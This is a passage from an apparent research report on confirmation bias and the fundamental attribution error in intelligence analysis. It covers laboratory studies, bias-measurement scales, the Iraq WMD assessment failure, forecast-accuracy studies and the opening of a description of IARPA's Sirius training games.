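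The emotional version uses a silent film of a woman who looks anxious while someone interviews her. In Snyder and Frankel's original study (1976), participants learned that the interview was about either an upsetting topic or a dull one. Anyone might fidget when answering upsetting questions, so participants should have taken her anxiety as stronger evidence of an anxious personality when the topic was dull. They judged her about equally anxious by nature in both cases.

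Gilbert, Pelham and Krull (1988) used this task to find out at what stage people make the error. Participants watched seven silent clips of a woman talking to a stranger, and she looked anxious in five of them. Some participants believed she was discussing embarrassing topics, such as her sexual fantasies, and others believed she was discussing harmless ones, such as foreign travel. Half of each group also had to memorise the list of topics while they watched.

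Participants who only had to watch judged the woman less anxious by nature when they thought the topics were embarrassing. Those who also had to memorise the topics largely failed to make this adjustment, even though they were rehearsing the information that could have explained her behaviour. Gilbert and his colleagues concluded that people infer a trait from behaviour quickly and with little effort, then adjust the inference for the situation, which takes attention. An analyst with two days to explain a troop movement may know about the order from the capital and still not allow for it properly.

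Gilbert and Malone (1995), in *The Correspondence Bias*, treat this incomplete correction as one of four ways in which the error can arise. In the case of the general who moved his brigades to the border, they might look like this:

- Lack of awareness. The analyst does not know that the capital ordered the move.
- Unrealistic expectations. She knows about the order but believes that a peaceful general would have refused it or delayed.
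- Inflated categorisation. Because she knows the general is under threat, she expects him to behave threateningly and sees an ordinary manoeuvre as a menacing one. She then has more apparent aggression to explain, and attributes some of it to him.
- Incomplete correction. She thinks "aggressive" at once, and adjusts too little for the order because she is busy.

Each of these problems needs a different remedy. A better source in the capital would help with the first, and more time would help with the last. Neither would help an analyst who is wrong about how often generals disobey orders. She would need to learn what most generals do in that position. Advice to "consider the situation" may even make the third problem worse, if thinking about the threat affects how she sees the manoeuvre.

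### One name or two

Ross introduced the term "fundamental attribution error" in 1977. Gilbert and Malone preferred "correspondence bias", which refers to inferring that a person's character corresponds to his behaviour. Clegg and colleagues treat the terms as synonyms, but Gawronski (2004), in an article subtitled "The fundamental attribution error is dead, long live the correspondence bias", argued that they refer to different things. He used "fundamental attribution error" for a general tendency to underestimate how strongly situations affect behaviour, and "correspondence bias" for a tendency to infer a disposition from behaviour that the situation constrained, whatever the reason for the inference.

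A reader in Jones and Harris's study can fully accept that the instructor caused the essay and still guess that the writer agrees with it. She is right about the cause, so she has not committed the fundamental attribution error in Gawronski's sense, but she may have inferred too much about the writer. The halved gap also suggests that readers knew the assignment mattered. Gawronski's view fits this evidence better than the claim that people overlook situations. His distinction matters for training, because teaching people that situations are powerful will do little for those who already believe it but fail to apply it.

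A third idea that often appears alongside these two is the actor-observer difference, the claim that people explain their own behaviour by their circumstances and other people's behaviour by character. Malle (2006) combined 173 published studies and found almost no such difference overall, with average effect sizes between −0.016 and 0.095. The difference did appear for negative events, but it reversed for positive events, with people giving themselves more personal credit than they gave others. It is therefore unsafe to support the fundamental attribution error with the familiar claim that people excuse themselves and blame everyone else. Malle's findings do not refute the essay and quiz results, which compare judgements of other people under different pressures.

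### Culture

Bauman and Skitka (2010) found correspondence bias in a majority of American adults, in all the demographic groups they compared. Whether it is "fundamental" to people everywhere is less certain. In Miller's (1984) comparison of India and the United States, American adults explained behavior more by character, and Indian adults more by the situation. Young children in the two countries did not show this difference, which grew with age.

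East Asian participants show the bias in essay tasks, but several studies have found it weaker under particular conditions. Choi and Nisbett (1998) found a much weaker bias in Koreans than in Americans when they made the pressure on the writer more obvious. Miyamoto and Kitayama (2002) found a weaker bias in Japanese participants than in Americans when the behaviour revealed very little about the writer's attitude.

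Lieberman and colleagues (2005) found that the quick first inference was similar across cultures, and traced the cultural difference mainly to the later correction for the situation. If they are right, upbringing affects how readily people make that correction, and training might too, though an hour of instruction is far less exposure than years of upbringing.

### How much an assigned essay should count

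We need a standard to call the readers' inference an error, and Bayes' rule provides one. Suppose a reader initially thinks there is a 0.5 probability that the writer supports Castro. After she reads a pro-Castro essay, her new estimate should depend on what share of supporters and what share of opponents would have written it.

| What the reader believes about the essay | Supporters who would write it | Opponents who would write it | Likelihood ratio | Probability that the writer is a supporter |
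|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assigned, and everyone complies | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Assigned, and some people refuse | 95% | 80% | 1.19 | 0.54 |
| Probably assigned, but possibly chosen | 98.5% | 71.5% | 1.38 | 0.58 |
| Freely chosen | 95% | 5% | 19 | 0.95 |

In the first row, the essay is no evidence. In the second, it is weak evidence because opponents are somewhat more likely to refuse, so the probability should rise to about 0.54. The error is any increase beyond that, so a reader who ends at 0.70 has overestimated by about 0.16.

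In the third row, the reader is also unsure about the situation. She thinks there is a 70% chance that the instructor enforced the assignment, so that everyone complied, and a 30% chance that students could in practice write what they liked. Her estimate should move further, to about 0.58. Walker, Smith and Vul (2022), in *Reconsidering the 'bias' in 'the correspondence bias'*, similarly argue that it can be reasonable to draw conclusions about character when one is uncertain. In their example, a museum visitor puts $5 in a donation jar while a stern attendant watches. An onlooker can see the donation but not the visitor's generosity or how much pressure the attendant exerted, and many combinations of the two would produce the same $5.

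Bayes' rule can therefore justify some of the gap that Jones and Harris found, but probably not all of it. Using the figures in the second row, and reversing them for an essay against Castro, gives probabilities of 0.54 and 0.46 for the two assigned essays and 0.95 and 0.05 for two freely chosen ones. The gap for assigned essays should then be about a tenth of the gap for chosen ones, but Jones and Harris found half. To justify half, a reader would have to believe that nearly two in three opponents would refuse the assignment, which seems implausible for coursework. The comparison is rough because the readers in the study rated attitudes, not probabilities.

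Funder (1987) raised a broader objection by distinguishing errors in laboratory tasks from mistakes about people in ordinary life. Experimenters usually show the behaviour vividly and mention the situation in a sentence, and few people outside a classroom write essays that contradict their views. Inferring character from behaviour may work well enough most of the time. It may be less reliable in intelligence work, since officials often act under orders and may behave a certain way because they know foreign governments are watching.

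*On the Robustness and Generality of the Correspondence Bias* reports four laboratory studies in which people had perfect information about both the behaviour and the situation. The bias appeared even when people could avoid it with a simple subtraction, and it survived a wide range of attempts to remove it. These results are difficult to explain as sensible reasoning under uncertainty. People also showed the bias when judging inanimate objects, so at least part of it may be a general failure to adjust for circumstances, with no special connection to beliefs about character.

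### The scoring scales

Clegg and colleagues measured the error with ten short scenarios, on topics such as romantic relationships, driving and giving money. In one, a fellow student gets an A in a course with a reputation for being hard, and participants rate their agreement that the best explanation is that the student is smart. Ratings run from 1 (disagree) to 7 (agree), and the researchers convert the average to a score from −100 to 100:

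bias score = (average rating − 4) ÷ 3 × 100

Someone with an average rating of 5.2 scores (5.2 − 4) ÷ 3 × 100, or 40. An average of 4 scores 0, which the researchers treat as unbiased because other work had found that people give about that rating to a good situational explanation. They describe −100 as a bias towards the situation and 100 as a bias towards character.

The scale is internally consistent, with a Cronbach's alpha of .68 before training and about .9 afterwards. Twenty untrained people took the team's tests twice, and their two scores on this scale correlated at .94. Their first scores averaged only 10.4, with a standard deviation of 24.2. If the scores followed a bell curve, about a third of the group scored below zero. So on this questionnaire, people were not strongly biased towards character before training.

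Dunbar and colleagues adapted the scenario "Ron's bad day" from Riggio and Garcia (2009) and wrote others like it, including one about a man named Alex who has a successful day. At each test, participants read one story about a bad day and one about a successful day, then rated how much ten factors contributed to what happened. Five factors concerned the person, such as personality and skills, and five concerned the situation, such as the weather. The researchers averaged the ratings for each set, on a scale from 1 to 11. Before training, the averages were almost equal, at 7.52 for the person and 7.36 for the situation.

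Keeping the two averages separate shows whether a person became less biased by noticing more about the situation or simply by giving character lower ratings, which a single score would hide. In Dunbar and colleagues' first trial, ratings of character fell after training, but ratings of the situation did not rise.

Morewedge and colleagues scored their attribution questions the same way as their confirmation bias questions. Several members of that team also worked on the Neglect of External Demands scale, which Scopelliti and colleagues published separately and tested much more thoroughly.

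| Scale | What people rate | Range | Reliability | Best possible score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clegg and colleagues | Agreement with explanations based on character, in ten scenarios | −100 to 100 | .68 to .91 | 0 in principle |
| Dunbar and colleagues | Five personal and five situational factors, in two scenarios | 1 to 11 for each set | .67 to .92 | None stated; character should fall relative to situation |
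| Morewedge and colleagues | Attribution questions in three matched versions | 0 to 100 | .68 to .78 | 0 |
| Neglect of External Demands | Confidence in a judgement of the person, in ten scenarios | 1 to 7 | .70 to .83 | 1 |

### Testing the Neglect of External Demands scale

Scopelliti and colleagues wrote 36 questions based on the four classic tasks, gave them to 150 Americans online, and kept the ten that worked best together. In one, a political magazine assigns a struggling freelance writer an article in favour of a senator, and participants rate how confident they are that she supports him. In another, two men toss a coin to decide which of them will tell new employees about successful sales methods and which about failures, and participants rate their confidence that the first man sells more. The score is the average of the ten ratings. A second group of 151 people averaged 4.08, with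 a standard deviation of 1.02. When 75 of them took the test again three weeks later, their two scores correlated at .73.

People who score high on one kind of question tend to score high on the others, which suggests that a common tendency underlies judgements of attitude, ability, emotion and morals. Low intelligence does not fully explain this tendency, since scores correlated only weakly with results on the SAT, the American university entrance test (−.12 for the verbal part and −.13 for mathematics). Scores correlated more strongly (−.31) with a test of whether people stop to check an intuitive but wrong answer, which fits the idea that correcting a first impression takes effort.

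The researchers then tested whether the scores predicted other judgements. In one study, 205 people acted as the head of an airline and rated twelve airport managers for promotion. Some managers had taken over airports where about 85% of flights left on time, and others airports where about 70% did. A manager whose airport slipped from 85% to 80% would have a higher final percentage than one whose airport rose from 70% to 75%, although the second manager achieved more. Participants could see the starting and final percentages. Those with high bias scores gave less weight to the change and more to the final percentage.

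Two studies involved small amounts of real money. In one, 300 people watched a quiz like Ross's and then bet on which of the two players would do better in a new quiz on mythology. Each additional point on the scale raised the odds of backing the questioner by 32%. In the other, 201 people invested a $1 bonus in one of two funds. The first had lost less than the market in a year when it fell, and the second had gained less than the market in a year when it rose. Each additional point raised the odds of choosing the second fund by about 75%.

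These choices are better evidence than another set of ratings, because all ten questions ask how confident people are in a judgement. Anyone who tends to pick high numbers will therefore seem biased, but that tendency cannot explain which fund a person buys. When the researchers later showed people a table with the market's result already subtracted, high scorers no longer rated the manager of the lagging fund above the other manager. Apparently they had failed to do the subtraction themselves, much as the account of incomplete correction predicts.

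The researchers studied groups of ordinary Americans and did not test whether people with low scores judge foreign officials more accurately. The evidence does show that the scale measures something that affects decisions about credit and blame. The scale predicts mistakes among high scorers, but this does not show that the lowest scorers are right.

### When a lower score means overcorrection

A study of confessions in the same article shows the problem. Scopelliti and colleagues had 130 people read a summary of an assault trial and rate the defendant's guilt from 1 to 7. For half of them, the summary added that he had confessed after hours of pressure and later withdrawn the confession. Among participants who scored above 5.25 on the bias scale, those who read about the confession thought him more likely to be guilty than those who didn't. Among participants who scored below 2.74, those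 who read about it thought him less likely to be guilty.

The researchers had not expected this, and suggest that low scorers overcorrected for the pressure. If guilty and innocent suspects are equally likely to confess under pressure, the confession is not evidence either way and should leave the estimate unchanged. It should lower the estimate only if innocent suspects are more likely to confess, or if the pressure reveals something else, such as a weak case. Some low scorers may have reasoned that way, or may have wanted to penalise the police. The finding also rests on few people. If the scores were distributed as in the earlier group, only about a dozen of the 130 would have been below 2.74. The finding needs replication, but it is a clear reason not to assume that the least biased score goes with the best judgement.

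Another of their studies supports the same conclusion. The researchers gave 200 people stories in which someone harms another person, either through carelessness or by accident. In one, a man recommends the tuna at a restaurant, and a colleague who orders it gets parasites. In the accidental version, a friend had praised the tuna to him, and in the careless version, the friend had complained that it was not fresh. People with lower bias scores put less blame on the man who could not have known, as they should, but they also put somewhat less blame on the man who had heard the complaint, which is perhaps too lenient. The scale may therefore partly measure a general reluctance to judge people.

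Clegg and colleagues' question about the A grade has a similar weakness. Suppose half the students are very able, and 40% of the able ones and 10% of the others get an A in the hard course. A student with an A then has a 0.8 probability of being very able. The course's difficulty worked against the student, so it makes the grade better evidence of ability. Someone who thinks about how hard the course was might well agree with the statement, while someone who has learned to reject explanations based on character will disagree and get a lower bias score.

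Their scale has a zero point, and they define scores below it as errors. But they compared the training conditions by how far scores fell, so a group whose scores fell below zero would appear to have learned more than a group that stopped at zero. This seems to have happened, since the statistics they report imply that the average player scored well below zero straight after one session of the game. On the Neglect of External Demands scale, nobody can score below the ideal, because the ideal is the lowest possible answer to every question.

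Unlike this scale, the original experiments by Jones and Harris included writers who had chosen their side, and a reader who refused to infer anything about those writers would have been wrong. Suppose two trainees both lower their confidence from 5 to 2 when a writer had no choice. When a writer did choose, one trainee stays at 6 and the other drops from 6 to 3. Only the first has learned to tell the two situations apart, but both would get the same score on a questionnaire in which nobody chose freely.

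An analyst could do harm by giving character too much weight or too little. Suppose she starts with a probability of 0.5 that a general wants war, then learns that the capital ordered him to move his brigades. If 95% of warlike generals and 80% of peaceful ones would obey, she should raise her estimate to 0.54. Estimates of 0.80 and 0.28 are both off by 0.26, but a scale that gives better scores for lower confidence in character would rank 0.28 above the correct 0.54. Now suppose he moved them without orders, as 70% of warlike generals and 10% of peaceful ones would. The probability should rise to about 0.88, and an analyst trained always to look for an explanation in his circumstances might fail to warn of war.

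## Evidence from analysts: failure inquiries and experiments

Most participants in the laboratory tasks were students or online volunteers, and working analysts might do better or worse. The evidence on analysts comes from inquiries into well-known mistakes, a few experiments, and counts of how often their forecasts came true.

### The assessment of Iraq's weapons

In an October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate, the US intelligence agencies jointly judged that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme, had biological weapons and mobile plants for making them, and probably held up to 500 metric tons of chemical weapons. After the 2003 invasion, investigators found no stockpiles of biological weapons, no substantial stockpiles of chemical weapons, and no evidence that Iraq had tried to restart its nuclear programme after 1991.

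The WMD Commission, a presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, reported on the mistake in 2005. Analysts had good reason to suspect Iraq, which had used chemical weapons, had hidden a nuclear programme before the Gulf War of 1991, and had never accounted for stockpiles it once declared. The commission's *Case Study* on Iraq does not fault their starting hypothesis, but criticises how it "hardened into a presumption". Analysts came to require proof that Iraq had no weapons, and they discounted reports that did not fit. The CIA's nuclear analysts said they could have concluded that Iraq was not rebuilding its nuclear programme only if a very well-placed, reliable source had told them so.

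The clearest example is the high-strength aluminium tubes that Iraq was trying to buy. Most agencies believed the tubes were for centrifuges to enrich uranium. But the tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in conventional rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said the new tubes were for rockets too, analysts called this a cover story. The agencies' own rocket specialists had advised that Iraq was asking for greater precision than a rocket needs. But these specialists did not know what precision was required for Iraq's existing rocket, the Italian rocket it was based on, or comparable American rockets.

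Nearly all the information about mobile biological plants came from one man, code-named Curveball, who had made it up. Satellite images from 2001 contradicted his account, but analysts put the discrepancy down to Iraqi deception. A senior chemical weapons analyst told the commission that he and his colleagues had been starting to think that Iraq did not have much of a chemical programme. Curveball's reports on biological weapons made them reconsider, because they reasoned that a country hiding one kind of weapon was probably hiding the other.

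Some of the contrary evidence came from people close to the regime. According to the National Security Archive's *PR Push for Iraq War Preceded Intelligence Findings*, the CIA had recruited Iraq's foreign minister, Naji Sabri, as a source and had secretly approached Iraqi scientists. Sabri and the scientists denied that the weapons existed.

Analysts were right to give official Iraqi denials little weight. Iraq would probably have said the tubes were for rockets whatever their real purpose, so the likelihood ratio of that statement was close to 1. For the same reason, the statement could not count as evidence for centrifuges. The tubes' match with the earlier rockets could count as evidence, since it did not depend on believing Iraq.

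The commission also found that analysts began to treat a lack of evidence as a sign of how well Iraq could hide things. An analyst might start with a probability of 0.9 that weapons exist, and think that any one search would miss them 80% of the time. If there are no weapons, a search will always find nothing, so each empty search has a likelihood ratio of 0.8, and ten independent ones should lower her estimate to about 0.49. If Iraq hid everything in the same way, the searches are not independent and the estimate should fall by less, but an empty search should never raise it, however skilful she thinks the Iraqis are.

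This looks a lot like confirmation bias, but the bias was only one cause of the failure. The commission also blamed scarce information, poor checking of sources, and officials who did not pass on doubts about Curveball. It found no evidence that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgements. Some errors can be explained without bias. The agencies more than doubled their satellite coverage of suspected weapons sites between 2001 and 2002, and analysts who did not know how much it had grown took the extra images as a sign of more activity on the ground.

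### Jervis's defence of the analysts

The political scientist Robert Jervis studied the same failure for the US government and reached a milder verdict. In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), he accepts that the analysts made significant errors, but argues that better analysis would have made them less certain without leading them to a fundamentally different conclusion. He thinks their inferences sometimes explained the information better than the alternatives that turned out to be correct. *The Slippery Nature of Secrets*, the Hudson Institute's review of the book, quotes him calling their reading of Saddam Hussein "very plausible, much more so than the alternatives".

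Iraq's history supports him. In November 1990, analysts had seen no sign of a coordinated nuclear weapons programme, and they judged that Iraq was unlikely to have a weapon before the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they learned that Iraq had been much closer to having one than almost anyone expected. Because analysts had been badly wrong to take a lack of evidence at face value, an analyst who assumed in 2002 that Iraq was hiding something was applying the obvious lesson.

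Jervis and the commission disagree less than they first appear to. The commission accepts that only a handful of Saddam's advisers knew about some of his decisions to give up the weapons, and it mainly argues that the agencies should have been "less wrong" and more open about what they did not know. Suppose the evidence, properly weighed, supported a 0.7 probability that Iraq had weapons, and the analysts wrote as if it were 0.95. They would have shown a serious bias, but an unbiased colleague would still have told the president that Iraq probably had weapons. On this reading, confirmation bias explains the analysts' excessive confidence better than it explains their conclusion.

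Jervis also criticizes analysts for often failing to ask what evidence should be present if they are right, and for ignoring what they might learn from its absence. An analyst who considered both would be estimating diagnosticity, as in the example of the soldiers' leave.

### What an inquiry cannot show

The commissioners knew there were no weapons before they read any reports, and they call hindsight "an occupational hazard" of such work. Heuer's CIA book describes experiments in which people tended to overestimate the probability they had given an event once they knew it had happened, and to underestimate it if the event had not happened. Analysts who talked to the commission may therefore have misremembered their own doubts. A reader who knows what the tubes were for will also find the rocket evidence more obvious than it was in 2002, among thousands of other reports.

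Jervis adds that people often reason backwards, taking a wrong answer as proof of a faulty method, although sound reasoning also produces wrong answers.

Inquiries also lack correct assessments to compare with the failures. Suppose analysts dismiss contrary reports in 90 of every 100 assessments, and one assessment in ten is wrong whether they dismiss such reports or not. Analysts will then have dismissed contrary reports in nine of the ten wrong assessments. An inquiry into those ten would probably blame the habit, although it made no difference. To discover that, the inquiry would also have to examine the 90 correct assessments, but governments rarely order inquiries into assessments that were correct.

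Jervis points out that comparisons within a single case can help a little. The State Department's intelligence bureau, the Energy Department and the Air Force all dissented from parts of the 2002 estimate, and the commission judged their views at least somewhat closer to the truth. This suggests that the agencies could have reasoned better at the time, but it is not strong evidence, because when several agencies disagree on several questions, some will be nearer the truth by luck.

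### Experiments on confirmation bias

In an experiment, the researchers know what the evidence supports because they wrote it. Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner (1989), in *Expert decision-making in evolving situations*, gave army intelligence analysts a realistic battlefield scenario and asked them which route the enemy would probably take. *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) describes the design. The analysts worked in pairs. They chose one of three routes, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, and then received three rounds of reports, revising their answer after each. Of the 15 reports in each round, three supported one of the two most likely routes, three supported the other, and nine were neutral.

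By the end, the pairs had seen nine reports for each of the two leading routes. If the reports were equally strong, the odds between those routes should not have changed. Yet confidence was generally high whichever route a pair first chose, and it tended to rise. Some of the rise may have been justified, because reports in favour of two routes also count against the third. The analysts' ratings of individual reports are harder to justify, because they gave significantly more weight to reports that supported their choice than to reports that contradicted it. They usually recognised when a report contradicted their choice, but often treated it as neutral and sometimes as a deliberate deception.

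Enemies do plant false reports, so the analysts had some reason to be suspicious. But they suspected the reports that contradicted their views, even though an enemy trying to mislead them would have at least as much reason to send reports that agreed with them. The analysts of Iraqi weapons did the same, and hindsight cannot explain this pattern in the experiment.

In a later experiment on a structured technique, Cheikes and colleagues found a similar imbalance in how 24 professionals, half of whom had worked as analysts, weighed evidence. Cook and Smallman (2008), in *Human Factors of the Confirmation Bias in Intelligence Analysis*, examined how analysts select evidence and whether a graphical display could help them. The idea is that a one-sided selection is easier to notice when all the evidence is shown in one picture than when it is scattered through pages of text.

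More recent work gives a better impression of analysts. Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024), in *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, tested 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets. Each problem gave them two hypotheses and 12 items of evidence, with a table that stated whether each item was consistent with each hypothesis. The researchers arranged the items so that a person's choices on two problems would reveal her method:

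| Method | Share of the 62 participants |
|---|---|
| Counted only the evidence for each hypothesis | 19.4% |
| Counted only the evidence against each hypothesis | 14.5% |
| Balanced both kinds | 66.1% |

On another pair of problems, 83% of the participants changed their answer when they learned that some of the evidence was not credible. Dhami and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment with 50 analysts, in which a small minority added up only the supporting evidence.

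The Dutch result is encouraging about one form of the bias, but the problems gave participants little opportunity to show the others. Participants had not committed to an answer beforehand, and they received the evidence already interpreted in a table. The army analysts had to choose a route first and then interpret each report themselves, which is closer to an analyst's job. The Dutch participants also had two hypotheses from the start, which may have helped, since people did better at Wason's number task when the experimenter gave them a second category to think about.

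Although the participants avoided confirmation bias, most made a different error. The probabilities they gave to the two hypotheses should have added up to 100%, but 92% of the participants gave probabilities that did not. For about two-thirds of them, the total was more than 100%.

Dhami and colleagues note that much of the earlier research, including the study of army analysts, used extremely small samples. They also cite a survey in which 113 analysts reported using deliberate strategies more often than intuitive ones at three of six stages of their work, and about equally often at the other three. These self-reports are weak evidence against bias, both because of the bias blind spot and because people can weigh evidence unfairly even when they reason deliberately.

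### Experience and framing

In *Developmental Reversals in Risky Decision Making*, Reyna and colleagues (2014) found that experienced professionals were more susceptible than students to framing, which means choosing differently when the same outcomes appear as losses instead of gains. Suppose one plan is certain to save 20 of 60 hostages, and another has a one-in-three chance of saving all 60 and otherwise saves none. People tend to prefer the first plan. But when the same plan is described as certain to let 40 hostages die, many prefer the gamble.

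The researchers gave 30 similar problems, framed as gains and as losses, to intelligence agents, college students and older adults. The agents showed larger framing biases than the students and were more confident in their decisions. The researchers suggest that experience makes people rely more on intuition. But the groups differed in more than their experience of intelligence work, so the job may not have caused the difference. Framing bias is also separate from the two biases this report covers, and agents prone to it may not be prone to the others. Still, the result makes it unsafe to assume that experience in intelligence work protects people from bias.

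### Attribution errors among professionals

There is little direct evidence on the fundamental attribution error in analysts. The analysts in the experiments above never had to explain a person's behavior, although analysts routinely do this when they write about foreign leaders.

The Iraq case hints at the fundamental attribution error. According to the WMD Commission, Saddam needed relief from economic sanctions, which gave him a reason to destroy his weapons, but he also needed to look strong at home and abroad, which gave him a reason to leave doubt about whether he still had them. So he destroyed his stockpiles and kept obstructing the inspectors. The weapons analysts took little account of these pressures and read the obstruction as a sign that he had something to hide.

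This resembles an attribution error, though the commission does not call it one. The example is imperfect because Saddam had deceived inspectors before, and his record was legitimate evidence about what he would do. The commission also doubts that thinking about his situation would have changed the agencies' conclusion. The experts on Iraqi politics also did not consider that he might have given up the weapons.

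The nearest test of professionals comes from personnel decisions. Swift, Moore, Sharek and Gino (2013) found that experienced professionals choosing candidates for admission or promotion gave too little weight to how difficult the candidates' circumstances had been. This gave an unfair advantage to people who had performed well in easy conditions. People who select candidates as part of their work therefore made the same error seen in the quiz game and the airline task.

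An analyst could make the same mistake by rating a foreign commander on his victories without asking how strong his opponents were. But the study concerns judgements of ability, where a selector can in principle adjust one number for another, and analysts have no such numbers for a general's motives. The study also doesn't show whether analysts would judge better or worse than recruiters. They may have more practice at thinking about the pressures on a person, but their suspicion of foreign governments may make their judgements worse.

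### How accurate analysts' forecasts are

Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, checked 1,514 forecasts from a Canadian intelligence unit's reports, written between 2005 and 2011. The analysts had given each forecast a numerical probability, and subject experts later determined whether the event had occurred. In 94% of cases, the probability was above 50% for an event that occurred or below 50% for one that did not. If confirmation bias and the fundamental attribution error regularly ruined analysts' judgement, their forecasts ought to be worse than this.

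The forecasts were also well calibrated. On average, the stated probabilities differed from the real frequencies by about 13 percentage points, mostly because the analysts were too cautious. Mandel and Barnes calculate that events the analysts rated at 75% would have been better rated at 90%. The analysts were more cautious on questions that were harder or more important to policymakers. Senior analysts were better than junior ones at telling events that would happen from those that would not. *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, a follow-up, used forecasts that analysts had expressed in words such as "likely". It found very good calibration, and again underconfidence, in the 2,013 forecasts that could be turned into numbers.

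Confirmation bias should push people the other way, towards overconfidence, as it apparently did with the army analysts. The Canadian results are therefore evidence against a large, uncorrected bias throughout all intelligence work. They do not rule out bias, however, because an analyst can reach a correct forecast through biased reasoning, especially when her favourite hypothesis is that things will stay as they are. About 90 of the forecasts were still wrong, and a count gives each error the same weight, although the harm from one like the error on Iraq can outweigh the benefit of hundreds of correct forecasts.

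Other evidence is much less favourable. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025) surveyed 1,894 national security officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partner countries. Most were military officers, and only some came from intelligence agencies. They estimated the chances that statements about world affairs were true, including one on whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Statements they rated 90% likely were true less than 60% of the time.

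Both studies used the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Someone who gives an event a probability of 0.9 scores 0.01 if it happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 0.5 to everything scores 0.25.

| | Mandel and Barnes | Friedman |
|---|---|---|
| Who made the judgements | Analysts in one Canadian unit | Officials from many countries |
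| What they judged | Forecasts in finished reports | Survey questions, answered quickly |
| Average Brier score | 0.074 | 0.280 |
| Usual error | Too little confidence | Too much confidence |

The average official in Friedman's study would have scored better by answering "50%" for every statement. The officials had some relevant knowledge, since the statements they rated as more likely were true more often, but their overconfidence outweighed its benefit.

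They were also more inclined to believe false statements than to reject true ones. Statements they gave a 90% chance of being true were true about 33 percentage points less often than that, while those they gave a 10% chance were true 22 points more often. A habit of looking only for reasons why a statement might be true would produce this pattern. Friedman does not test that explanation, but he recommends that intelligence agencies make sure analysts always consider several hypotheses.

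Both sets of results can be right. The Canadian analysts wrote about their own subject, had time to think, and made forecasts they knew their readers would rely on. Friedman's officials answered 30 to 40 questions chosen by somebody else. He describes his results as a measure of intuition, which is only one part of a finished judgement. Time and expertise may have corrected a good deal of overconfidence before the Canadian reports went out, but the questions were too different for us to estimate the size of that effect from the gap in scores.

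The Canadian unit is also not necessarily typical. In *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, Stastny and Lehner (2018) examined 99 forecasts by US analysts. According to Friedman's summary, the analysts were overconfident on some subjects, underconfident on others and poorly calibrated overall. Friedman also cites a study of 199 judgements about the spread of nuclear weapons, taken from the same series of US estimates as the Iraq estimate. Those judgements were quite overconfident at first but improved over time.

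### How large and how general the biases are

Analysts do show confirmation bias, but how often seems to depend heavily on the task. They showed it clearly when they chose an answer early and then had to interpret ambiguous reports from an enemy who might be lying. In a Dutch experiment that gave them two hypotheses and evidence already sorted into for and against, about one in five relied on supporting evidence alone. Much intelligence work resembles the first situation more than the second, so one in five is probably too low an estimate for that work. The experiments are too few and too small to support a general effect size for the profession.

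Even a rough estimate of how prone analysts are to the fundamental attribution error would be a guess. The personnel study shows that professional experience does not remove the error, but this does not mean that analysts are as prone to it as the public. Dhami and colleagues' Dutch participants averaged 2.3 on a test of whether people stop to check an intuitive but wrong answer, compared with 0.5 among staff and students at a British university. In Scopelliti and colleagues' research, people who did well on such a test tended to show less of the attribution error. Analysts may therefore be less prone to it than the volunteers who usually take the questionnaires, in which case training would have less to correct.

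## How the training games work

IARPA began the Sirius programme in October 2011 and planned two phases over 50 months. The first phase covered confirmation bias, the fundamental attribution error and the bias blind spot. The second covered anchoring (relying too heavily on one number or fact), representativeness (judging probability by resemblance, as people did with the engineers and lawyers) and projection (assuming that other people share one's feelings and values).

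### What IARPA wanted to find out

In *SIRIUS Overview*, Rita Bush, the programme's manager, gave three reasons for using games: people learn by doing, they can fail safely, and they can repeat exercises many times. Military trainers already used games and simulations, but intelligence agencies rarely did. Bush also said that researchers studying serious games, which are games made to teach or train, had treated each game as a "black box", so nobody knew which parts made it effective. IARPA therefore wanted the teams to vary features such as time pressure, rewards and the type of story, and to measure the effect of each.

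Bush also listed the lack of a standard measure of cognitive bias as an obstacle. The teams had to write questionnaires to evaluate their games while they were still building them. A team doing both can easily end up teaching to its own test without meaning to. The plan also included a common test, and a laboratory at Johns Hopkins University was to check the teams' results.

Several teams competed, and each phase had three rounds of building and testing. IARPA set numerical targets for reducing bias and kept only the best-performing games from round to round. Two teams remained at the end. The competition rewarded quick improvement in questionnaire scores, which matters when judging the designs.

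### One episode of *Missing*

A team led by the defence contractor Leidos made *Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes*, a three-episode detective game that takes about an hour. Symborski, Barton and colleagues (2014) describe the first episode in detail.

The game opens with a short video about Terry, a sociable woman whom everyone seems to know. She has been out of touch for a day, and her worried brother asks the player, who lives next door, to look around her apartment. The video is meant to make the player suspect a kidnapping. It does not mention bias, because the designers wanted people to behave naturally at first. In the trials, however, players had just answered a questionnaire about the same biases, so some may have guessed what the game was for.

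The player then searches the apartment by clicking on objects. Some fit a kidnapping, such as a red smear on the refrigerator. Others suggest that Terry planned to leave, such as a gap in a row of suitcases. The rest, such as dry cleaning on a door knob, suggest neither. The game records which objects the player examines and treats as important. The player later searches Terry's home office for signs of either money trouble or romantic trouble.

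The apartment is a good place to teach diagnosticity. Suppose the player starts with a 0.5 probability of a kidnapping. A smear might have a probability of 0.15 after a kidnapping and 0.10 otherwise, since kitchens are messy, so it raises the estimate only to 0.60. A missing suitcase might have a probability of 0.1 after a kidnapping and 0.8 if Terry went on a trip, so it lowers the estimate from 0.60 to about 0.16. The suitcase is much stronger evidence, and a player who spends her time on the smear has made a mistake. But the designers classify the objects by the side they support, as Clegg and colleagues do with the questions on their scale. A player could therefore conclude that the suitcase matters because it contradicts her theory, rather than because it is much more likely to be missing under one explanation than the other.

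Other scenes test for the fundamental attribution error. The player watches Terry fidget in a lift and has to say whether she is a nervous person. Later a woman called Stephanie is abrupt and vague on the telephone, and another character asks whether Stephanie is evasive. The player can attribute her behaviour to her personality or to her situation.

The episode ends with an after-action review, where the teaching starts. It has four main parts:

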